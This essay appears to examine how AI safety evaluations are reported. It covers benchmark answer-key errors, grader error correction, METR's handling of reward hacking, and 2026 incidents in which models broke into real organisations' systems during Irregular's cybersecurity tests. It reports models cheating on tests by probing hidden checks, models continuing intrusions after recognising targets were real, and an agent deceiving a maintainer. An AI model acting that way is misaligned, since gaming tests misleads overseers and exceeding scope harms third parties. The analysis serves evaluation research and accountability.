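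The clarification also changed one part of Besiroglu's account. Epoch now wrote that the agreement "did not prevent us from disclosing to our contributors" that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The two statements are compatible if the contract barred Epoch only from disclosing OpenAI's name and the details of its access. But in that case the secrecy clause doesn't fully excuse Epoch, which could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying and let them decide whether to take part.

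Critics also doubted the safeguards. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. One contributor answered that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it. Other commenters worried more about testing than training, because a company that can run a hard benchmark on every experimental model can use it to steer its research. One commenter said some contributors had thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI and would not have wanted to help a developer this way. The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the holdout set was a sham, since OpenAI would have the 50 problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them. He is right that it could, but he gives no evidence that it did or planned to. The holdout would still have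 protected against accidental leakage of the solutions into training, a common problem.

The case for telling readers about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath does not depend on whether OpenAI cheated. When OpenAI announced o3, Epoch had not verified the model's 25% score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he thought the score was legitimate but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation. A short note beside the score would have told readers in December, rather than late January, that OpenAI had commissioned the problems and held the solutions.

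Epoch corrected its pages and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they started work. Its announcement now includes a conflict-of-interest statement, and Epoch discloses on the page for the current version that OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to part of it.

### From one error in twenty to 42%

When FrontierMath launched, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20, which they compared to the rates in other major benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the launch estimate as 7%. By then, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

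On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that on 12 June Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, which is more than the notice had suggested. Scores rose "across the board" while the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

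The wrong estimate had already affected Epoch's analysis. In October 2025, Epoch added up every recorded attempt by any model and found that models had solved 57% of the problems in the first three of its four difficulty tiers at least once. It guessed that further attempts would level off below 70%. Allowing for errors in 10% of problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably beyond current models. But 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers turned out to need correction or removal, so some problems probably looked too hard for the models only because the answer key was wrong. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version, although it was also a much stronger model.

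Epoch hasn't explained why the first reviews missed so much. A FrontierMath problem can take a specialist days, so a reviewer who did not solve it from scratch might well have accepted a plausible but wrong solution. The second reviews used the same kind of reviewer, but by 2026 models had become good enough that their disagreement with an answer key was worth investigating.

Mathematicians in Leipzig also found errors in their benchmark that spring. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions compiled by 49 mathematicians. After an AI review flagged 16 possible mathematical issues, the mathematicians made 12 revisions, most of them minor, and removed three questions. In later rounds they corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. The fourth corrected answer matched neither the original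 nor the model's, which is a good argument for having the question's author check. Expert-written physics questions have also needed extensive correction. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that auditors rechecked physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and traced most of the apparent model errors to the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79% after the recheck.

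The Leipzig paper is also a good example of attribution. It lists every contributor and states that they received no payment, that a research institute paid for the model runs on the questions, and that a company called Surge AI carried out some of those runs. It also discloses that Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the questions into research areas and that the authors checked the result. FrontierMath's corrected version has a changelog with the number of problems changed, and Epoch kept the old version available. But the changelog does not identify the AI models or the people who reviewed the problems. Epoch's notes don't mention any developer amending a report that had used the old scores, and a changelog on a benchmark's website doesn't help someone reading a two-year-old PDF.

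### When hired people use AI

Attribution to a human also assumes that the human did the work. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid 44 workers to summarise medical abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and ran the summaries through a classifier trained to recognise AI text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study was small and the classifier imperfect, but a follow-up by the same group found a rate of around 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use language models and making them harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

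More recent figures are similar. Zhang, Xu and Alvero reported in 2025 that 34% of participants recruited through an online research platform admitted using a language model to answer open-ended survey questions. People may under-report something they suspect is against the rules, and the models available in late 2026 are far better than those the participants had.

None of these studies covered professional developers or biologists hired for safety tests. Their rates of AI use could be lower because they are better paid, or higher because they use AI in their ordinary work. Their AI use would also be harder to detect. A classifier can examine the text of a summary, but a developer who asks a model whether a test is fair and then enters a 2 leaves only the number. OpenAI's entry test in 2024 checked whether developers could label problems well, not how they would produce the labels later.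 The company's announcement does not mention whether they could use AI, and neither does the paragraph on crowd workers in the Opus 4.6 card.

AI help can improve the work: AI reviewers caught errors in FrontierMath and Leipzig that mathematicians had missed. The danger is undisclosed help on a step that a report presents as a human check on AI. If three labellers consult the same model, their labels may amount to one opinion. If that model comes from the same family as the one being tested, the labels may also repeat the tested model's mistakes.

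## How the errors of automated graders change a result

Developers and evaluators often disclose that an AI model graded a test. Readers also need to know how the model graded it and how often its grades were wrong.

An automated grader works from a rubric, a written standard for what counts. Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model gives dangerous help with chemistry. The rubric might define dangerous help as any step the user could not find in a textbook. Someone gives the grading model the rubric and one conversation and asks for a verdict. If the verdict is a score from 1 to 10, someone must also choose a threshold, say 7, above which the conversation counts as dangerous. Software repeats this for every conversation and calculates the share above the threshold. A person may then do a human spot-check, reading a sample and comparing their own verdicts with the grader's.

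The grader's threshold and rubric both affect the result. With a threshold of 5, the grader would catch more dangerous conversations but also flag more harmless ones. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra swapped a dangerous DNA sequence for a harmless one and then helped anyway. One rubric could have counted that as a refusal and another as help.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, warns that an AI model counting refusals can make systematic mistakes that skew the result in one direction. Grading more outputs does not remove this kind of error. False alarms make a model look more dangerous if the grader counts harmful answers, and safer if it counts refusals.

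### Correcting a raw rate

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. **Sensitivity** is the share of the bad transcripts that the grader flags. **Specificity** is the share of the good transcripts that it leaves alone. "Bad" and "good" here mean what careful human reviewers would conclude. The rate that the grader reports is then:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

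The first half of the sum is the bad transcripts that the grader caught, and the second half is its false alarms.

If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity checks 1,000 transcripts, of which 10 are bad, it flags nine of the bad ones and about 20 of the 990 good ones. The raw rate is then 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%, even though most people would call the grader accurate. This happens because bad transcripts are so rare that even 2% of the good ones outnumber them.

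Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s for surveys that rely on imperfect medical tests. In the example it gives 0.9% ÷ 88%, or about 1%, which is right.

The correction depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. If the developer wrongly estimates specificity at 97%, the corrected rate is about minus 0.1%, which is impossible. A grader with that specificity would flag about 30 of 1,000 transcripts even if none were bad, and this one flagged 29. If the developer wrongly estimates specificity at 99%, the corrected rate is 2.1%. An error of one percentage point can therefore double the corrected rate or make it meaningless. Sensitivity matters much less when the behaviour is rare. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of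 90% would raise the corrected rate only to about 1.2%.

Developers estimate specificity from the human spot-check, so readers need to know how large it was. If reviewers read 100 good transcripts and find that the grader wrongly flagged two, their best estimate of specificity is 98%, but with a sample that small the real figure could plausibly be between 93% and 99.8%. The corrected rate could then be between zero and nearly 3%. With 1,000 good transcripts and 20 false alarms, the upper limit falls to just under 2%, but the lower limit is still zero. Narrowing the range to between about 0.7% and 1.3% would take around 10,000 transcripts, ten times as many as the developer originally wanted to grade.

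For rare behaviour, it is easier for people to read every flagged transcript. In the example, that means reading 29 transcripts, which removes the 20 false alarms but does not find the bad transcripts that the grader missed. Reviewers have to sample the 971 unflagged transcripts to look for those. If they read 100 and find nothing, there could still plausibly be nearly 30 bad ones among the 971. A developer that has read only the flagged transcripts should therefore describe its figure as a minimum.

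The same arithmetic helps interpret published rates. Gray Swan's tracker measures reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut without doing the task. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The scorer for GPT-6.2 Astra, whether human or automated, probably had a specificity of around 99% or better, because a worse scorer would have produced false alarms in more than 0.8% of cases. The true rate could still be zero. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, missed cases matter much more than false alarms. If its scorer had the 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity of the example, the true rate would be about 69%.

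### METR's review of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve of success against task length.

Software can check whether a run succeeded, but a model can sometimes pass the check by cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation looks for such cheating. AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and people flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores. The process covers about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks.

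GPT-5.4, which METR added to its chart in April 2026, at first appeared to have a time horizon of roughly 13 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). After human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, the estimate from the same runs fell to about 6 hours.

The lower figure is better, but it also has errors. Reviewers check only flagged runs, so any cheating that wasn't flagged still counts as success, which can make the figure too high. METR's standard rule can also make it too low, because it counts a cheating run as a failure even though the model might have completed the task honestly if it had tried. OpenAI recommends that reports show which successes the evaluator disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, since a lower time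 horizon makes its model look further from dangerous autonomy, but its recommendation would make it easier for outsiders to challenge such a figure.

METR (2026) came close to following this advice in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR published what happened to the time horizon under three rules:

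| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

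The range is huge partly because few of the tasks are very long. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the informative long tasks. How reviewers judge a handful of runs can therefore determine where the curve crosses 50%.

The confidence intervals show how much each estimate might vary by chance under one rule, but not how much it depends on the choice of rule. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 95% confidence interval 5 to 40" would reasonably conclude that 71 hours was very unlikely, yet METR got 71 hours from the same runs by leaving some of them out.

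The best way to score cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. Counting it as failure shows what the model reliably does when given work with conditions attached, although it probably understates what the model could do. Counting it as success makes some sense in a cybersecurity test, where finding a hole in the environment is itself a worrying skill, but very little in a test of ordinary programming. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of similar length, which is wrong if it cheats mostly when it is stuck.

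METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, but said it had not changed its conclusions as a result. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

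Other evaluators define cheating differently, and their numbers are hard to compare. Gray Swan's tracker gives Claude Opus 5.5 a reward-hacking rate of 4.1%. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, gives the same model an 11% probability of cheating on its CheatBench test, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The two tests use different tasks, so both figures could be right. METR says that prompts and the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. A safety report that gives only "the cheating rate" omits most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

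### When the grader is a relative of the model

Checking the first grader's work with a second AI model is much cheaper than using a human reviewer, but the check is useful only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Suppose there are 100 bad transcripts and each model misses 10 of them. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only about one. But if they both miss the same six, the developer will be far too confident in the double check.

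There is good evidence that AI models share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one of the leaderboards, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also shared many errors, even when different companies had built them.

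In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes were, then had some of the models judge the others' answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. Earlier researchers had found that models prefer their own writing, and this result extends the bias to the answers of similar models.

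Neither study used safety transcripts, so the figures do not measure how much a Claude model would underreport another Claude model's misbehaviour. But some underreporting is likely, and it could bias comparisons between developers. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of transcripts, and a grader with 98% specificity catches 90% of the bad transcripts from a competitor's model but only 70% of those from a model in its own family. It would report misbehaviour rates of 10.8% for the competitor's model and 8.8% for the related one. A developer that corrected both rates with the same average sensitivity would still conclude that its own model was safer.

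Anthropic relied heavily on related models when it assessed Claude Opus 4.8. The previous model, Opus 4.7, summarised the new model's training transcripts and scored how well it followed Anthropic's written principles. Two models ran about 2,600 audit sessions, and one of them was a version of Opus 4.7 that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that the scores might reflect Opus 4.7's biases. It checked whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, and concluded that such favouritism was not a large influence.

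That was a sensible check, but it could detect only a bias towards the Claude name. If Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 would both rate an evasive answer as honest, Opus 4.7 will pass it whichever model it is attributed to. Finding errors that the models share requires a sample of transcripts graded by people who have not seen the AI verdicts. Using graders from several companies, as Anthropic did for one comparison in the Opus 4.6 card, also helps, but the results from Kim and colleagues suggest that it helps less than one would hope, because the best models tend to make the same mistakes.

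The grader can also miss behaviour because the evidence is not in the text it reads. In the review of Opus 4.8's training, the model's written reasoning speculated about how to satisfy a grader, in ways that departed from the purpose of the task, in about 0.1% of episodes. Anthropic then used an experimental tool that tries to translate a model's internal activity into words. Its output suggested that the model was adapting its behaviour to a grader in about 0.5% of sampled episodes and was aware of being graded in about 5%, though Anthropic considered some of the cases harmless. A better rubric would not have closed this gap, because Opus 4.7 was working from the training transcripts and had no access to reasoning that the model had not written down.

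### Why evaluators use automated graders anyway

The obvious reason to use automated graders is the volume of material. For Opus 4.6, a Claude model summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts. A person spending five minutes on each would need more than 12 years of full-time work to read 300,000. The realistic alternative is for a person to read a small sample, which will usually miss behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts.

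Automated graders are also cheap, and they can be more consistent than people. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, using rubrics with 8,316 items in total. Marking one attempt took human experts tens of hours, while an AI judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini did it for about $66. Compared with human marks, the judge had an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, which is useful for choosing between judges. But a reader cannot use it to correct a rate, because the formula requires sensitivity and specificity separately.

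Human graders also disagree with one another, so it is fair to compare an automated grader with a typical person doing the same job. OpenAI made that comparison in *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei, Soskin Hicks and colleagues, 2025), a test of medical conversations. Physicians and GPT-4.1 judged whether the same model replies met particular criteria, and GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the seven themes. This is strong evidence for automated grading when experts have already written down what a good answer contains. However, both studies came from the company that built the grader, and an outside replication would be more convincing.

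The results are worse when the grader has to rely on its own judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026). METR had earlier found that AI agents' performance on software tasks drops substantially when the work is scored holistically and not only by automatic tests. So automatic tests can also score work too highly, even when no one has cheated.

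An AI model can reasonably decide whether an answer contains a listed laboratory step. It is harder to write a rubric for subtle dishonesty, and this is also where a grader related to the tested model is most likely to share that model's view. Safety reports now use automated graders for both, and readers should trust the results about dishonesty less unless people have checked them.

### What a report should disclose about its grader

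ISED asks evaluators to disclose the grading model's version and prompt, the rubric they gave to any human graders, and how far people checked the automated scores. STREAM, a reporting template for chemical and biological tests, also has items on graders. The errors above call for a slightly longer list:

- The grading model's exact version, the prompt, the rubric and the threshold. Changing any of these can change the rate while the tested model stays the same. If the rubric is too dangerous to publish, the report can at least describe how it treats borderline cases such as partial help.
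- Sensitivity and specificity as separate figures, with the number of good and bad transcripts behind each. Without the sample sizes, a reader cannot tell a corrected rate of 1% from one that could be anywhere between zero and 3%.
- Whether those figures come from the model under test. A grader that people validated on last year's model may miss the new model's subtler failures, and its sensitivity will then be lower than the report claims.
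- Who did the human checking, and whether they saw the AI verdict or used AI help before giving their own. A reviewer who starts from the grader's answer is likely to repeat some of its mistakes.
- Which company built the grader, and whether it also built the tested model. If it did, the report should give the results of an unrelated grader or of human reviewers on the same sample.
- What the grader read. It may have seen the full transcript, only the final answer, or a summary that another model wrote, and it cannot flag what was left out.
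- The result before and after human review, the rule for disputed cases, and the result under any other reasonable rule. For GPT-5.4, this is the difference between 13 hours and 6.

None of this requires publishing dangerous material. The human-checked sample takes the most work, but developers that already do spot-checks have most of the data. For a minor test, a developer could reasonably skip the checking and report the raw rate with a note that nobody has measured the grader's errors.

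## The 2026 incidents in test environments run by Irregular

A faulty test environment can distort a score, as a wrong answer key or a biased grader does, but it can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests in environments run by the security firm Irregular. The companies agree on most of the facts but give different accounts of who was at fault.

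### What Irregular did and what its clients did

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a Tel Aviv company that raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. Before releasing a model, AI developers hire Irregular to find out how much the model could help an attacker. Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its public account of the incidents, that a job typically takes 48 to 72 hours, during which it runs at least thousands of simulations on the model due for release and on at least one other model for comparison.

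The tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a simulated network to find hidden information. Irregular's engineers built the network and invented the company the model was supposed to attack. One scenario was based on the threat of a dishonest employee trying to get a company's private data. Irregular wrote that both its clients and its staff had considered this an important risk.

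The clients handled other steps themselves. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told Claude in its own prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic also ran the models without the filters that normally block misuse, to measure their full ability. But Irregular's environment was connected to the internet, so Claude came across real systems, which it treated as part of the exercise.

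Anthropic describes the work of outside partners like Irregular as "independent, third-party assessments". That label fits these tests poorly, because Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular built the network they described. The division of labour in OpenAI's tests is less clear, because OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models "were told they did not have internet access" without identifying who told them.

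### What happened

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Irregular's environments. Two days later, Anthropic began checking the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Four of the six runs affected the same company, which happened to have the same name as Irregular's fictional target, and in those runs Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic could at first contact only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

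On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had missed a set of test sessions in its first review, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that all four incidents happened in evaluations that Irregular had built.

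OpenAI reported on 4 August that a model had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. Meta confirmed a similar breach by its Muse Spark model the next day. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Nobody has published the total number of victims, and readers cannot calculate it by adding up the disclosures because, according to Irregular, models from several clients targeted the same company.

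### How each party assigned responsibility

Anthropic gave two explanations for the open internet connection that are not fully consistent. It blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", which suggests that the two companies had different ideas of how the environment should work. It also wrote that a misconfiguration had left the machines online without either company knowing, which suggests a simple mistake. Irregular's account is ambiguous in the same way. The company wrote that it had made internet access available unintentionally, but it also defended "controlled internet access" as critical to some realistic tests and promised clearer documentation of each test's setup to prevent misunderstandings.

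If an engineer at Irregular left a connection open by accident, Irregular is mainly at fault. If Irregular meant some machines to be online and Anthropic did not know, both companies are at fault for the handover. The setup instructions they exchanged would probably settle which happened, but neither company included them in its post.

Anthropic added that "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture" it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In a blameless postmortem, an engineering team describes a failure without punishing individuals, so that people speak openly about what went wrong. This is a good way to find causes, and a company that treats a supplier's mistake as its own has a strong reason to check the supplier's work next time. But the statement covers only the fixes, and the words "as if" mean that Anthropic was not accepting responsibility. An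 organisation whose systems Claude entered cannot tell from this statement who owes it compensation.

Anthropic also changed its mind about how much the models were to blame. In July it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed its incidents and a separate one at AISI to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

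The change seems right. All three models in the July disclosure had the same false information about the internet, but they behaved differently when they saw signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on, while an internal research model stopped on its own. Anthropic rightly cautioned that three incidents in different scenarios are not a controlled comparison, but a misconfigured network cannot by itself explain why a model carries on after noticing that a target is real. Blaming the model also does not shift responsibility to anyone else, because only Anthropic controls its training.

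Irregular took the opposite view, writing that the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any model's abilities or behaviour because the real site had weak security and most leading models could easily have broken into it. That is a reasonable argument about ability, but it does not address whether a model should stop when it realises that the target is real.

OpenAI blamed "a misconfiguration in the testing environment" and did not directly fault anyone for it. Its account of the damage came from Irregular, the firm whose environment had failed. Irregular had found no effect beyond the affected site's own data and was still investigating. Anthropic, by contrast, had read its own transcripts and could describe each incident itself. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions with outside testers, and so indirectly admitted that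 these arrangements needed work.

Meta blamed Irregular the most directly. It told CNN that a "misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses", had given the model internet access (quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's running log of such incidents, 2026). The statement attributes the whole error to the supplier. Calling Irregular independent also distances Meta from a test of its own model that it had commissioned.

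**Google** had known about its three cases since July but said nothing in public until The Wall Street Journal contacted it. According to the newspaper's account, which Willison quotes, Google stayed silent because Gemini had not harmed the companies it broke into and had ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that the target was real. Google deserves some credit if its model stopped every time. But under this reasoning, the company whose model broke in decides whether the break-in mattered.

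Irregular published its unsigned account later in August. It blamed the clash of names on "human oversight", meaning a lapse rather than supervision. It said that it normally checks whether an invented name belongs to a real company, but that its first check missed this one because the domain was not widely known. It argued that the public disclosures all concerned one underlying issue in "a single evaluation scenario" and were "not materially separate incidents".

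Anthropic contradicted this, writing that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and only one involved the clash of names. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one. Irregular also wrote that it had waited to post until all the relevant customers had commented, but Google did not comment until September. Irregular may not have known about Google's cases in August, or it may have left Google out because Google had not yet commented.

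Woodward also pointed out that Irregular had offered three explanations for the clash of names: a failed check, an obscure domain, and the chance of someone registering a matching domain after the test is built. He thought only one could be the real cause. That is a little strict, because a quick check is most likely to miss an obscure domain, so the first two could both be true. But if the third is true, no check at the design stage could have found the clash. Irregular could settle the matter by giving the year the domain first appeared, without naming the company.

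Other critics were harsher. Zack Korman, who runs a cybersecurity company, called the post "full of excuses". Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec said that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problems before it began selling tests. Woodward noted that the post gives no dates or named owners for the promised improvements, so outsiders cannot check them. He also thought the post's statement that there was no evidence of a breach at "a customer" could mislead readers, because the victims were not customers.

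Irregular states in its post that the affected third parties were notified. The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether they were, a criticism that seems to be wrong. Either the reporter overlooked the statement or Irregular added it later.

### The checks that each side could have made

Before each job, Irregular could have checked for an open connection in seconds by trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), called such precautions "basic control measures". In the same article, Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive of Gray Swan, argued that the industry probably needs new best practices. He may be right about future models, but open connections are an old problem, and Gray Swan is in the same business as Irregular.

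TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* more usefully criticizes Irregular for defining the limits of the test by the target's name rather than by what the model had permission to reach. If the network had blocked every address outside the simulation, it would not have mattered whether the fictional company shared its name with a real one.

Irregular explained that misbehaviour is hard to spot in these logs because they are full of attacks the model is supposed to carry out. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. This is a good defence against the charge that nobody read the transcripts closely enough, but it does little to excuse the network monitoring, because any outgoing connection from an environment that is supposed to be sealed is a fault, whatever the model uses it for.

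Anthropic could have run the same test of the connection before writing a factual claim about another company's network into its prompt. It acknowledged that both companies could have validated the connections, watched the logs during the tests and read more transcripts. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information, and Anthropic thought that telling Claude it had internet access might have changed its behavior.

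Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting its review, so reading the transcripts earlier would not have taken long. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic already had a monitoring system that sent about 50 agent runs a week to its researchers, according to the personal blog ai.rud.is (2026), but the system did not cover all of its agents' work. The review was also incomplete, so Anthropic's published count was wrong for nearly six weeks.

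OpenAI learned of its incident from Irregular on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had alerted Irregular. OpenAI's post does not mention any check by OpenAI that could have caught the problem sooner.

None of the published accounts identifies who was responsible for making sure that the prompt matched the network. A safety report could have correctly credited Anthropic with the prompt and Irregular with the environment, and the mismatch would still have existed. A reviewer who saw only one company's work might have found nothing wrong with it.

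### How AISI reported its own incident

AISI had a similar incident in the same month, in tests it ran itself. It published its *Incident Report* on 4 August, a week after detecting the problem. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a real open-source project, who turned it down. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

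The table compares AISI's report with the longer accounts of the Irregular incidents.

| Account | Models named | How often it happened | When the author found out | Faults the author found in its own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | 3 incidents, in 6 of 141,006 runs | 24 July, a day after it began looking | Did not check the connection, watch the logs live or read enough transcripts |
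| OpenAI, on Irregular's test | None | No number of runs | 29 July, from Irregular | None directly; promised to review its arrangements with testers |
| Irregular | None | "A handful" of cases, fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations | No date | Left internet access on; missed the clash of names |
| AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 actions, in 10 of 122 runs | 28 July, and contained it within about an hour | Left internet access open, had no monitoring built for the test, and misconfigured some prompts |

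AISI's numbers are detailed enough to compare the two models. AISI did 43 runs of Mythos 5 and 35 of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's out-of-bounds actions came from a single run, so the other nine out-of-bounds runs must have been Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 therefore went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. Irregular's figure of "fewer than 1 in 10,000" does not allow this comparison, because Irregular did not break it down by model or give the number of simulations behind it.

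AISI was also more specific about its own mistakes. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not finish the task without breaking the rules. AISI wrote that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also admitted it could not be certain when the agent knew its actions were real.

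AISI handled disclosure better than containment, but disclosure was also easier for it than for Irregular. It had designed and run the whole test, so it had no client's secrets to protect and no supplier to argue with about blame. The behaviour began on 25 July, and a general security alarm detected it only on 28 July. AISI did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, the day before it published, and in this respect it was slower than Irregular. Willison was surprised that AISI had placed no network restrictions on the agents.

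### What the system cards disclosed

The January incident happened during tests of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a few weeks before Anthropic published the model's system card. The card mentions "expert partners", but a reader who learned of the incident in September could not tell from that phrase whether Irregular was one of them, or whether any score in the card came from the faulty environment.

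Anthropic's July post mentions two cybersecurity benchmarks in the Mythos 5 system card, CyberGym and ExploitBench, but does not connect Irregular's challenges to any figure in the card. OpenAI did not name the model that broke into the website, so readers do not know which system card to check. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's post uses that name only in its account of AISI's incident.

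Neither Anthropic's July post nor OpenAI's August post mentions amending a system card, though adding a note to a card's changelog would have been easy. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents did lead Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating in its August 2026 Risk Report.

Six runs out of 141,006 are too few to change an average score, but if the environment was online for those six, it was probably online for others in which the model never attacked anyone. Internet access could raise a model's score by letting it look up documentation or download tools, or lower it by letting it waste a run on the wrong target. A card that reports results from such an environment should at least state that the model may have had internet access.

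### What followed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and announced on 31 August that it was resuming them. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, outside testers must now run tests in hardened environments without internet access, monitor them continuously, and have the model look for weaknesses in the environment beforehand under close human supervision. They must also confirm whether a task is possible. This last check matters because, in the January incident, Opus 4.6 accidentally put its own target out of reach. SC Media reports that it tried and failed eight times to leave the task before looking for other targets.

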